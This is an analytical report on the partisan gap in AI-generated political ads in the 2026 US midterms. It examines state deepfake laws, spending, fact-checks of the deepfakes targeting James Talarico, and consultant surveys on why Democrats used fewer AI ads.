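Texas has a ban but no general disclosure rule. Under a 2019 law, it is a crime to make a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The law has large gaps:

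- It covers videos, so a cloned voice in a radio ad falls outside it.
- It applies only if the maker intended to deceive, so a sponsor can argue that an absurd scene was satire.
- For the November election, the 30-day period began on 4 October. The national Republicans' Talarico deepfake came out in March and the Citizens for Sanity one by June.

In 2025 Texas legislators considered a bill to require disclosure in political ads that used AI or substantially altered real images, according to The Texas Tribune. It passed the state House but did not become law. Paxton's Genesis ad still carried an AI disclaimer, which appeared after about 20 seconds, according to Dale Leal. A disclaimer makes it harder to prove an intent to deceive, which may be why the campaign included one.

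The courts have made strict laws hard to defend. A California law banned some deceptive election deepfakes and required labels even on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied Kamala Harris with a cloned voice, challenged it, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck it down for violating the right to free speech. The judge also struck down a related California law that required large online platforms to block such content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

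Wesleyan's published totals don't list AI ads by state, so they allow only a rough comparison of where the ads ran with where disclosure was required. If 28 states had laws, 22 did not. AI ads had run in 34 states by 11 October, so at least 12 of those states must have had a law, or 11 if California no longer counts. Sponsors were not confining AI ads to states without rules. The ads didn't necessarily break any law, because many state laws cover only deceptive portrayals close to an election.

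Individual races are consistent with that. Massachusetts had no rules for AI ads when Shortsleeve's campaign imitated Maura Healey's voice. Michigan had since 2024 required disclaimers on political ads made substantially with AI, but El-Sayed was still the subject of an AI-generated video.

The larger problem with the legal explanation is that state laws apply equally to both parties. In the Texas Senate race, for example, Paxton's and Talarico's supporters were subject to the same rules. State law could still produce a party gap if Republicans' primaries or most heavily advertised races were mainly in permissive states, but after the primaries both parties were advertising in the same battlegrounds.

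Federal broadcasting law treats candidates and outside groups differently, but in a way that should have favoured Democrats. A station may not censor or reject a candidate's ad because of its content if the candidate appears or speaks in it, and commercial stations must sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office. Because stations can't censor these ads, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that the people they target can't sue the station for libel. Outside groups' ads don't have these protections, so a station can refuse a group's deepfake and risks a lawsuit if it airs a defamatory one. Streaming services and websites can set their own rules for both kinds of sponsor.

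Candidates therefore had a stronger right than groups to put a deepfake on television. In the Ohio Senate race, the Republican candidate's campaign bought about $10,000 of advertising in the two weeks to 11 October. Groups paid for nearly all the pro-Republican ads, so stations could have refused them. The campaign of the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, spent $6.9 million, and stations had to accept its ads.

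### What the explanations leave over

Total spending explains very little of the gap. Sponsor type could explain more, but even the most favourable assumption about it, combined with the Republican spending advantage in the four Senate races, predicts a gap of at most 2.2 to 1, which leaves a large difference unexplained. To produce the gap in the September count, the share of ad money that Republican groups and party committees put into AI ads would have had to be about 2.7 times that of their Democratic counterparts, and at least 3.3 times for the October count.

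Primaries probably raised the Republican share of the small May count, but they can't explain why the share was higher in the autumn. Having no federal rule made it easier for both parties to run AI ads without a disclaimer, but Democrats seldom did.

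## What the ads showed: cases from both parties

Money, sponsor type, primaries and state law leave most of the gap unexplained. The content of the ads suggests another cause. In the cases journalists and fact-checkers described, Republican sponsors mostly used AI to show real opponents in scenes that never happened, which is very hard to do with a film crew. The few Democratic sponsors they identified mostly used it for symbols, jokes and crowds.

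The best-documented cases come from the Texas Senate race, where at least nine AI ads between March and September targeted James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator and Presbyterian seminarian.

### The Texas primaries and the first Talarico deepfake

Ken Paxton's campaign first used AI against a fellow Republican, Senator John Cornyn. In mid-January it released a 40-second ad in which Cornyn, the incumbent, dances with Jasmine Crockett, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination. The dances are called the "Senate Swing" and the "Washington Waltz" (Deseret News, 2026). Paxton's post about the ad, which The Texas Tribune quoted, said that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner".

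Small text at the end described some of the video as AI satire, CNN's Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. Cornyn's campaign also used AI, without a disclaimer, to mock a third Republican, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" by showing him holding a Pomeranian.

In March, shortly after Talarico won his primary, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second online ad in which a lifelike deepfake of him reads real posts from his social media accounts to the camera. Most dated from 2021 and dealt with race, religion and transgender issues. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* quotes one that read "in my faith, God is nonbinary".

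But the fake Talarico also admires the posts as he reads them, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks. A viewer would learn what Talarico had written but also get the false impression that he had recently reread it with pride. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that it had only visualised Talarico's real words, but had no comment on the added remarks.

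The committee labelled the ad with the words "AI GENERATED", which stay on screen for almost the whole 85 seconds in small, mostly faint type in a bottom corner. In the NRSC's transcript, the narrator also calls it a "dramatic reading". Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that he missed the label on first viewing and that most people wouldn't immediately recognise the video as fake. An ad like this counts as labelled in any tally of AI disclaimers, even if few viewers notice the label.

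### Citizens for Sanity and the "Daisy" remake

In June, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days. PolitiFact's fact-check *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes the group as a conservative nonprofit, but The Daily BS (2026), a partisan newsletter, called it a pro-Trump PAC.

In the best-known ad, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" that includes the words "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero found that lyric inaccurate because Talarico had said in an interview on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a technology journalist who called the ad "undisclosed AI political advertising".

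Three of the other ads worked differently from one another:

- Talarico is a dishevelled street preacher with a "God is nonbinary" sign around his neck, and a woman hurries three children past him.
- Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" in front of a border fence, while tattooed men with guns cheer.
- Two women discuss a new language called "Talarico", a joke about his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus" instead of "women".

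Two actors could have performed the joke about language. AI made the most difference in the other scenes, which depend on showing Talarico himself.

The six ads had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so probably fewer people saw them there. The group's six-figure budget for the song campaign was modest for a Senate race.

In August a PAC supporting Paxton used AI to remake "Daisy", a famous Cold War ad, according to Giatti's *Pro-Paxton PAC reimagines Cold-War era LBJ ad* (2026). The original, from President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, cut from a small girl counting petals to a nuclear explosion. The remake shows Talarico as a doctor preparing to operate on a young child, according to Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026). It went further than the Senate committee's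 March ad, which had started from things Talarico wrote. By August he had publicly opposed the kind of operation the remake shows him preparing to perform.

### The Bible and the crayons

Paxton's own campaign released its Talarico deepfake, "King James", in early September. It opens with the fake Talarico hunched over a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis: "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." He then creates six genders, describes Jesus as a "radical feminist" and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". Dale Leal noticed that he starts writing with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon over an open Bible. Paxton then appears and says he approved the message.

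The disclaimer that appears after about 20 seconds reads, "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." It mentions only the video, although the voice is also synthetic. Viewers who realized that the desk and the crayons were fake could still have believed that Talarico once gave the speech.

Paxton's supporters defended the ad as quoting Talarico. The headline of Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) includes "with James Talarico's own words", but its summary calls the monologue fictional. Gore (2026), in FactCheck.org's *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that the ad repeats several statements Talarico made and leaves out the context of some. FactCheck.org also found phrases in the ad that he had not said, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms*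 (2026).

The origins of the best-known lines show how much the ads changed. The table draws on Tuquero and Dale, The Texas Tribune, The Washington Times (2026), PolitiFact and The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*.

| Words or image in an AI ad | Sponsor | What Talarico said |
|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | Paxton | In 2021 he declared that "God is nonbinary". He later explained that he meant God transcends gender. |
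| God creates "six genders" | Paxton | In a 2021 legislative debate he discussed chromosomal variations and the biological complexity of sex. |
| "A Christian who hates Christianity" | Paxton | He used these words on a podcast in March 2021. He added that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings more radical than any political philosophy. |
| A border mat reading "Everybody is welcome" | Citizens for Sanity | In a January 2026 debate he said the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". |
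| He loves "trans children" | Citizens for Sanity | An interviewer asked in 2023 what he loved besides family and friends. He named the trans children who had come to the state Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves. |
| "Changing the gender of all your offspring" | Citizens for Sanity | He said in June 2026 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. |
| "Oh, this one is so touching" | National Republican Senatorial Committee | There is no evidence that he said it. |

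"God is nonbinary" and "a Christian who hates Christianity" are Talarico's own words, with at most a change in verb tense. "Six genders" is a hostile paraphrase of his argument about chromosomes, and the line about offspring contradicts his stated position. An ad that mixes real quotes with distorted or false ones is harder to rebut than a complete invention, because a candidate who calls it fake has to admit that some of it is real.

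Paxton also quoted Talarico misleadingly without AI. An earlier ad used six real video clips of Talarico, and the Dallas Observer found that "I love the trans children" was probably the one furthest from its original context. Another Paxton ad showed Talarico's real remark about the welcome mat but cut it off before he mentioned the lock. *Paxton's Uvalde Comment in Full Context* (Robertson, 2026), another FactCheck.org article, found that Talarico and the Democratic Party did something similar in September, when they posted a snippet of Paxton's 2022 comments on the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, without the full context.

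AI let Republicans make videos of remarks that had no usable footage. The posts were text, and the Republican National Committee's research arm had circulated the "hates Christianity" remark in June as podcast audio. AI also joined comments from different years and settings into one fluent speech. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own.

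Little was spent on running "King James" at first. The ad can't have cost much more than $800,000 to run between 8 and 27 September, even counting the spending that Paxton's campaign coordinated with the party. Much of its audience probably came from news coverage and unpaid sharing.

### Talarico's replies

Talarico answered with a television ad at the start of October. In it, he walks through a dim warehouse lined with televisions playing the Republican AI ads. He says Paxton is lying about his record and making fake AI videos of him. He then denies belonging to the Chinese Communist Party and denies supporting "sex change surgeries for kids". He adds that he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough".

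Zelly Martin, a communication professor at the University of Tampa, had told Tuquero in June that candidates have to spend time answering false stories when they could be presenting their own message. The ad is an example, because Talarico paid for airtime to tell Texans that he was not a Chinese communist. It also showed them the fakes again.

It also exposes a problem with the definition of an AI ad. The pictures on the warehouse televisions are AI-generated, so a strict definition would include Talarico's ad, even though it complains about AI ads. Wesleyan probably didn't count it, or else it ran very little. Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million on advertising between 28 September and 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, but known AI ad spending by everyone other than Republicans rose by only about $3 million between the September and October counts.

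A second ad, which Talarico posted on 12 October, accuses Paxton of "selling off Texas" and says that data centers bankroll him and get tax breaks while residents pay the bill. A notice describes the ad as made by humans, not AI. No law required the notice, but it suits an ad about data centers, which supply the computing power for AI. Paxton had tried to take the same side on data centers. Raw Story's *MAGA Senate candidate touts anti-AI plan in post* (2026) pointed out that his social media posts in August endorsing a pause on building them carried a "made with AI" label.

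Talarico's campaign had therefore made not using AI part of its message, so even a harmless AI-generated background shot would have embarrassed it.

### Republican ads in other races

Several Republican ads placed an opponent beside a national Democrat whom Republican primary voters dislike. The Kentucky ad against Thomas Massie, which Axios calls the "throuple" ad, also shows him dining with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. The Maine ad with Barack Obama and the Texas ad with Crockett are milder examples. Attack ads have long put two photographs side by side to suggest a friendship, and AI now lets ad makers show the two people touching.

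All three ads targeted Republicans, and rivals in the Kentucky race quickly copied the technique. Ads supporting Massie showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. They also included an obviously unreal AI image of an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap.

Burt Jones's ad before the June runoff for the Republican nomination for Georgia governor was also plainly unreal, even though AI generated all of it. It showed his opponent, Rick Jackson, shovelling money into a furnace and inflating a hot-air balloon with his breath. Like Brad Raffensperger's pugil-stick fight, it is a deepfake only in the strict sense. Viewers can understand it as they would a newspaper cartoon, without a disclaimer.

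Brian Shortsleeve's radio imitation of Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey was much harder to detect. Listeners had no visual clues, such as odd hands, crayons or floating balloons, and a good voice clone sounds like any other recording.

Local parties also made AI ads. In February the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three attacking Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic governor who had taken office the month before, The Express Tribune reported. Without AI, a county committee could hardly have afforded three video ads about a governor who wasn't on the ballot. The Republican strategist Brady Smith said AI was now cheap enough for such groups.

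Dale described the Talarico reading as the latest in a year-long series of AI creations by the Senate Republicans' campaign committee. A committee like that gives its party a routine way to make AI ads, whichever candidates are running.

### Who made the Democratic ads

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) doesn't name the sponsors of the roughly 18 Democratic ads on the project's September list. Axios' June survey of AI in campaigns named two Democratic candidates who had used AI in ads, Harry Dunn and Jasmine Crockett.

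Dunn's ad in Maryland's 5th congressional district attacked the cryptocurrency industry and AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, rather than a person. Both spend heavily on congressional races. The ad shows men throwing golden basketballs, with "Crypto" and "AIPAC" on their suits. The scene is symbolic, and Dunn could have paid to film it with actors and props.

Crockett's ad used AI to make her own campaign look better. It showed her with a massive crowd, and her campaign would not directly answer Texas journalists who asked whether the image was AI-generated, according to Dale. In one respect this was more deceptive than Jones's hot-air balloon, because a large rally crowd is believable and suggests to voters that a candidate has more support than she does.

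Other Democrats used AI outside paid advertising. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a fictional video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. Republicans were paying to air similar invented scenes, and Newsom's video shows that not all prominent Democrats opposed deepfakes of their opponents. It doesn't belong in a count of ads, though, because it was free to post. Crockett's video of herself and Trump as babies was a similar joke.

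Counting free posts might not favour Democrats. Trump's administration regularly used AI images in its communications, and in June the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted what appeared to be a picture of Talarico as a woman. A check using Google's AI tool Gemini found that Google's AI had produced or edited most or all of the picture.

Andrew Cuomo, the Democrat turned independent who ran for mayor of New York in 2025, is a borderline case. Besides his AI ads about Zohran Mamdani, he released one that showed him as a subway conductor, a stockbroker, a stagehand and a window washer.

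One of the most harmful uses of AI in a recent campaign came from the Democratic side. During the 2024 Democratic presidential primaries, a consultant for candidate Dean Phillips hired someone to clone Joe Biden's voice for automated calls. The calls urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, whereas none of the Texas ads tried to keep people from voting.

If Dunn's and Crockett's ads are both on Wesleyan's September list, about 16 Democratic ads remain unidentified. Democratic ads averaged about $620,000 each, so many of the 16 probably had sizeable audiences. They are more likely to contain replacement footage or brief symbolic shots than fake Republicans, because a Republican shown in a widely aired deepfake would have had good reason to complain. This is an inference from the lack of a scandal, and only a list of the ads could confirm it.

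### Whether the parties used AI differently

Nearly every Republican ad described here shows a real opponent doing or saying something invented, while neither of the two Democratic ads does. Most of the Republican ads were attacks. One of the Democratic ads attacked two interest groups, and the other promoted the candidate.

However, journalists chose these cases because they were strange or outrageous. A Republican ad in which AI generated a handshake or a sunrise would not have made the news. Talarico also accounts for much of the sample. His old remarks on God and gender gave Republicans unusually good material, and another Democrat might not have inspired nine deepfakes.

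The spending figures suggest that the famous ads were not typical. Groups backing Paxton spent less than $3 million on advertising in the months when Citizens for Sanity's six ads and the "Daisy" remake appeared, according to Fortune. If that figure includes both sponsors, the seven ads made up less than 5 percent of the $66 million that Republicans had spent on known AI ads by Wesleyan's September count. Most of the money went into ads that attracted far less attention, and some of those may have used AI as blandly as any Democratic ad did.

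There are still good reasons to think that Republicans wanted invented scenes more than Democrats did. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told Tuquero that before AI such falsehoods would have required a full movie studio. A campaign can film or license ordinary footage without AI, but it has no other practical way to show its opponent singing in a dress. If Republicans wanted more such scenes, they would have used more AI even if both parties were equally comfortable with the technology.

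The parties' choice of issues may also help explain why Republicans ran more AI-generated ads. Travis Ridout said in the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* that Republican ads commonly mentioned transgender athletes, locker rooms and puberty blockers, and often attacked fellow Republicans over them. These attacks usually depend on something the opponent once said or voted for, and AI can turn a sentence about it into a scene. High prices are easier to illustrate with footage of a real shopper in a supermarket.

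But campaigns could run the same attacks without AI. PBS found ads about transgender issues aimed at Democrats in Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Texas, and described one in Kansas that relied on clips from a real 2021 podcast appearance. Democrats also had vivid material about their opponents. Newsom's handcuff imagery could have gone straight into a paid ad about corruption, and Talarico's campaign could have made a deepfake of Paxton reciting the Uvalde comments.

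A preference for invented attack scenes seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in Wesleyan's October totals of about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones. To do so, such scenes would have to make up about 152 of the Republican ads, or 85 percent, and none of the Democratic ones. If they made up half of the Republican ads, Republicans would still lead by 89 to 26 in all other AI ads combined. The true proportion is unknown, but 85 percent seems too high for a list that also includes ads with much less conspicuous AI visuals.

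The ads can't show why Democrats made so few scenes of this kind, because a consultant would have produced the same ad whether they thought deepfakes were wrong, expected voters to punish candidates for using them, or preferred to film real people.

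## What Republican and Democratic campaigns said about their choices

Republican strategists said AI made ads faster and cheaper to produce, and that their side was more willing to take risks. Reporters often attributed Democratic restraint to fear of losing support or trust for using AI, but the Democrats they quoted by name talked more about honesty and a general scepticism of the technology.

### A fear that both parties may have shared in 2024

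Fear of a backlash was not always specific to Democrats. For *Promise and Peril*, a study of how US campaigns first used generative AI, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 people between October and December 2024, ten before the election and ten after. The interviewees, some of them anonymous, were political consultants and sellers of political AI tools from both parties, and people in the technology industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, published the study in November 2025.

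Tim Harper summarized the main finding in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). He said campaign staff and consultants believed that voters would punish candidates who made deepfakes, and that this belief did more than anything else to prevent harmful uses in 2024. He did not say that one party believed it more than the other. By late 2025, he thought the belief was crumbling "in a bipartisan way".

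AI companies also restrained campaigns. Three presidential candidates, the Republican Francis Suarez, the Democrat Dean Phillips and the independent Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, although Kennedy's returned with another company's model. *CDT's Spotlight on Elections* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology's email announcing the study, credits such company policies with helping to prevent misuse.

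Twenty interviews, some with people who didn't work on campaigns, can't show how common the fear was or whether the parties felt it equally. But Wesleyan's estimate of less than $50,000 spent on AI ads in the 2024 cycle is consistent with both parties holding back, though the tools were also less capable then. If both parties started out afraid, it's unclear why Republicans lost that fear so much faster.

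### Speed, cost and a taste for risk

In *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026), Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who directs the Center for Campaign Innovation, said Republicans had a professional advantage because "we're willing to push the envelope on this stuff and take risks". He added that there was "no prize for running an artisanal campaign".

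Joanna Rodriguez, the communications director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, said AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work".

AI let the committee show a quote on video without a recording of it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had told the news site Punchbowl News during a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us." No recording existed, so for an ad in October 2025 the committee generated a video of a smirking Schumer saying it. Weigel described the backlash as brief and minor. The mild backlash probably made the next ad easier to approve, and Axios reported that by April the committee had made more than half a dozen such ads against Democrats. One used a video-game theme to attack Senate candidates in Michigan.

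Low production costs alone can't explain why Republicans used AI ads more than Democrats, because Democrats could buy the same tools. The savings were also small compared with the price of airtime. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 to run each AI ad on Wesleyan's October list, so saving $10,000 on production would have cut the total cost by less than 2 percent.

Cost and speed matter more for videos that a campaign posts online for little or nothing. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 22 AI attack ads since April, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report from mid-October. That is nearly one a week, a pace that would be hard to maintain using a film crew.

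Republicans talked less about getting attention, but some of their ads were clearly meant to attract it. Their Senate committee made a fake scene of Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, outside a women's bathroom, and joked in the AI disclaimer that the real Cooper had "much tinier hands". FiftyPlusOne speculated that sponsors make ads like this less to persuade voters than to give sympathetic influencers something to share, which can bring in followers and donations. A sponsor with that goal would have little reason to worry about annoying undecided voters.

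Wilson considers AI videos of opponents acceptable if they reflect things the opponents really said, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which summarises another New York Times report. The Schumer video meets that standard, but Mike Collins's deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff does not, because it shows Ossoff saying he has only seen a farm on Instagram, which he never said. Wilson's rule can therefore defend the party's milder ads, but Republican sponsors did not always follow it.

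The available statements also do not include some of the sponsors who had the most to explain. Citizens for Sanity, whose AI-generated ad showed James Talarico singing in a dress, did not answer Tuquero's questions.

### Trump's example

Democrats could produce ads as cheaply as Republicans, but they did not have a president who regularly shared AI images. In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025), Sanders and Schneier noted that Donald Trump had posted an AI-generated picture of himself as pope on official White House accounts. They saw a gap opening between the parties' use of AI and expected it to widen.

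Defending his Ossoff deepfake, Collins said, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." Axios wrote that the White House's digital team set the tone for the party. FiftyPlusOne suggested that Trump's fondness for AI had created a "permission structure" for Republican candidates, but acknowledged that nobody could know for sure. Harper listed the AI videos from Trump and the White House among the signs that campaigns were losing their fear of punishment.

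Collins had a tactical reason to say this, because he was running for the Republican nomination and a comparison with Trump's White House would have pleased many primary voters, whether or not the White House had inspired the ad. The practice also began before Trump's second presidency. The Republican National Committee released its AI ad about Joe Biden in April 2023.

Still, Trump's example could help explain why Republicans lost their fear of AI ads first. They could see the leader of their party post invented scenes and keep his supporters. Democrats could see this too, but pointing to Trump's example was a much less attractive defence for them. Gavin Newsom posted his AI videos as parodies of Trump. Trump's influence is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one candidate's defence of his own ad and the judgement of several observers.

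### Reports that Democrats feared a backlash

Axios reported in April that many Democratic operatives were wary of privacy risks and worried about what AI would do to their jobs. The article also said that "some operatives", whose party it did not give, warned that campaigns making deepfakes could annoy voters or look dishonest.

Weigel came closer to the usual explanation the same month. He wrote that becoming known for AI imagery carried too much "social risk" on the left, where low-quality AI content, dismissed as "slop", angers progressives. This was his own analysis, and he didn't attribute it to a named Democrat.

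Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report of 24 October that Democrats were "shunning" AI ads and portraying them as typical of a party that "doesn't care about the truth". The passage describes a hope that AI ads would hurt Republicans. A party that believes voters dislike AI ads could also have a separate fear that running them would hurt the party itself.

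ABC News' *Nervous about falling behind the GOP* reported in May 2024 that Democratic strategists were already cautious about AI but worried that Republicans would make better use of it.

None of the Democrats whom Axios and Weigel quoted by name said they avoided AI ads because the ads would lose votes. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that many Democrats were using AI but that there was "a lot of skepticism", and that he saw less of it among Republicans. He didn't say what worried the skeptics. A strategist who thinks voters would punish AI ads may prefer to tell a reporter that the party objects to them on principle.

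People have less reason to posture when they answer surveys. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) breaks down many answers by party. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, from the newsletter Anchor Change, does the same for its May survey of 68 campaign professionals.

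| Answer | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work every day | AAPC | 64% | 49% |
| Say AI's role in campaigns over the past year was mostly positive | AAPC | 56% | 21% |
| Want more government regulation of AI in campaigns | AAPC | 53% | 82% |
| Use AI to generate images, video or audio | Anchor Change | 61% | 25% |
| Are very or somewhat concerned about a voter backlash | Anchor Change | 52% | 61% |
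| Have a formal AI policy | Anchor Change | 10% | 32% |
| Think AI will be essential within one or two election cycles | Anchor Change | 65% | 86% |

Democrats were slightly more worried about a backlash. Anchor Change's percentages fit a sample of 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, which would mean that 16 Republicans and 17 Democrats were worried, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in content creation, 19 Republicans to seven Democrats, is much harder to attribute to chance. But the respondents volunteered and may not have been typical of either party.

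Worry alone probably can't explain the difference in content creation either. Suppose worried Democrats were as likely as worried Republicans to generate AI images, video or audio, and likewise for those who weren't worried. A 9-point difference in worry could then produce at most a 9-point difference in content creation, but the actual difference was 36 points. Worry could explain more only if it affected Democrats more strongly, perhaps because they expected their own voters to be angrier.

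Anchor Change found that 60 percent of respondents were concerned about backlash when asked directly, but only 27 percent chose it as one of their top concerns, making it the second-least common choice. Inaccurate output was the most common choice, at 75 percent.

### Honesty, hypocrisy, jobs and privacy

Julie Johnson, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, wrote a bill that would let candidates sue opponents who run "materially deceptive" AI ads. During her later primary against Colin Allred, she told Weigel that she didn't much mind AI ads that used her face, but she objected to a fabricated image of her with Trump and Kristi Noem, a member of his cabinet, "because that's just never happened".

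The image came from the New Leadership PAC, a group supporting Allred, and his campaign distanced itself from it. At least one Democratic group put a real opponent in an invented scene, as Republican groups did.

Other Democrats took a stricter position than Johnson. The Decoder reported that the National Democratic Training Committee rejects AI videos of opponents outright because it believes they damage democratic debate and voters' trust. At an awards event for campaign professionals, some Democrats on a panel warned that AI copies of real people had created new ways to spread misinformation, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*.

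Consultants in the two parties disagreed less about ethics than their ads might suggest. The AAPC asked them about a realistic AI recording of a candidate reading a quote that had appeared only in print, which is close to what the Republican committee did with Schumer. If the ad disclosed its use of AI, 48 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats considered it ethical. Without disclosure, 68 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats considered it unethical. One Republican wrote that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors". A Democrat worried that without penalties the side "most ruthless in making stuff up" would gain an unfair advantage.

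Democrats who object to deception would avoid deepfakes but could still use AI to depict a sunrise or a handshake. In the same survey, 77 percent of Democratic consultants saw nothing unethical in using AI for a minor edit, such as adding an American flag to the background. FiftyPlusOne cites figures, apparently from the association's 2025 survey, showing that 56 percent of Democratic consultants accepted ads made entirely with AI if the use of AI was disclosed.

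This objection leaves much of the partisan gap in Wesleyan's list unexplained. Raw Story reported that nearly half of the 220 or so ads included AI-generated versions of real politicians. Even if Republicans had made all of those roughly 110 ads, they would still have made about 68 of the others, while Democrats made only about 26 AI ads of any kind.

Fear of looking hypocritical could explain why Democrats avoided harmless uses too. Raw Story reported that Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project thought using AI could hurt Democrats' reputations more because they were calling for it to be regulated. Weigel wrote that even cleaning up a photo with AI was risky for candidates who had warned that AI threatened jobs or had criticised data centers. This risk applies mainly to Democrats and doesn't depend on the ad being deceptive, so it fits the breadth of the gap better than an objection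 to deepfakes does. However, these accounts come from a political scientist and a reporter, not from campaigners explaining their own decisions.

Concern about jobs could also have directly reduced the number of Democratic AI ads, because an AI scene can replace paid work by artists and camera crews. Weigel found a "dread" of job losses among Democrats that Republicans didn't share. The Decoder reported that unionised staff at progressive groups worried about their jobs and that the groups received angry emails about using AI. A consultant who defends film crews may also be defending their own business, so principle and self-interest are difficult to separate. In the AAPC survey, only 15 percent of consultants ranked job losses among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, compared with 63 percent for deceptive deepfakes. Those figures combine the parties, so the share for job losses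 may have been higher among Democrats.

Privacy is a weaker explanation for the gap in ads. The main risk is that staff will upload voter data or internal documents to an AI company's system, and they don't need to upload either to generate a crowd scene. Republicans had the same concern. Gizmodo reported that a trainer at a conservative convention advised activists to run AI on their own computers when they handled sensitive documents, but also told them the movement had to embrace the technology to win.

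### The Democratic National Committee's rules

The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude but allowed them to use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A committee official told Axios that Gemini integrated well with the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the new policy.

These rules restricted which AI products staff could use, but neither Axios nor Weigel reported a ban on AI ads. The official's explanation was practical, not moral, and a committee that objected to AI in principle probably would not have approved Gemini for everyday work.

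The rules covered only the committee's own employees, not the candidates, consultants and outside groups that pay for most Democratic ads. In Anchor Change's survey, 82 percent of Democratic campaign professionals used Claude, one of the two products the committee had barred.

Democratic campaigns were more likely to have their own rules on AI. About a third of the Democrats in the survey had a formal AI policy, compared with a tenth of the Republicans, and more than half of the Republicans had no policy. A policy may permit AI ads, but if it requires someone to approve each use, the campaign is less likely to produce a fake video in an afternoon and may lose the speed that Rodriguez valued.

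### Democrats who wanted more AI

Some Democrats thought their party was making a mistake. "Democrats should be using AI in ad-making," Julian Mulvey told Weigel. Mulvey makes ads at Fight Strategies, which produces content for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. He supported California's disclaimer requirements and its rules against putting words in opponents' mouths, but thought AI offered too many possibilities for visual storytelling to ignore.

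Mulvey's position shows that Democrats could reject deepfakes and still make many AI ads. Few did, which again suggests that a dislike of deception was not their only reason for reluctance.

Maya Hutchinson, a co-founder of the progressive advertising start-up BattlegroundAI, told NOTUS in 2025 that she expected AI to be "in every part of the workflow". She and Mulvey both had commercial reasons to encourage Democrats to use AI, but many Democrats without a product to sell also seem to have thought it was important. In Anchor Change's survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that AI would soon be essential to staying competitive.

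Democrats were already using AI where voters wouldn't notice. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic research group, used it to vet about 250 Republican candidates, according to The Decoder. Swing Left, another Democratic group, used an AI app to look for patterns in hundreds of canvassing conversations, including one with a Pennsylvania man who called AI "terrible". In Anchor Change's survey, 68 percent of Democrats used AI for research, compared with 58 percent of Republicans, but Democrats were far behind in using it for pictures, video and audio.

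This pattern would fit either a worry among Democrats about their reputation or an objection to deceptive images. The two motives are hard to separate because both apply to what voters see. A general objection to AI would have reduced both kinds of use.

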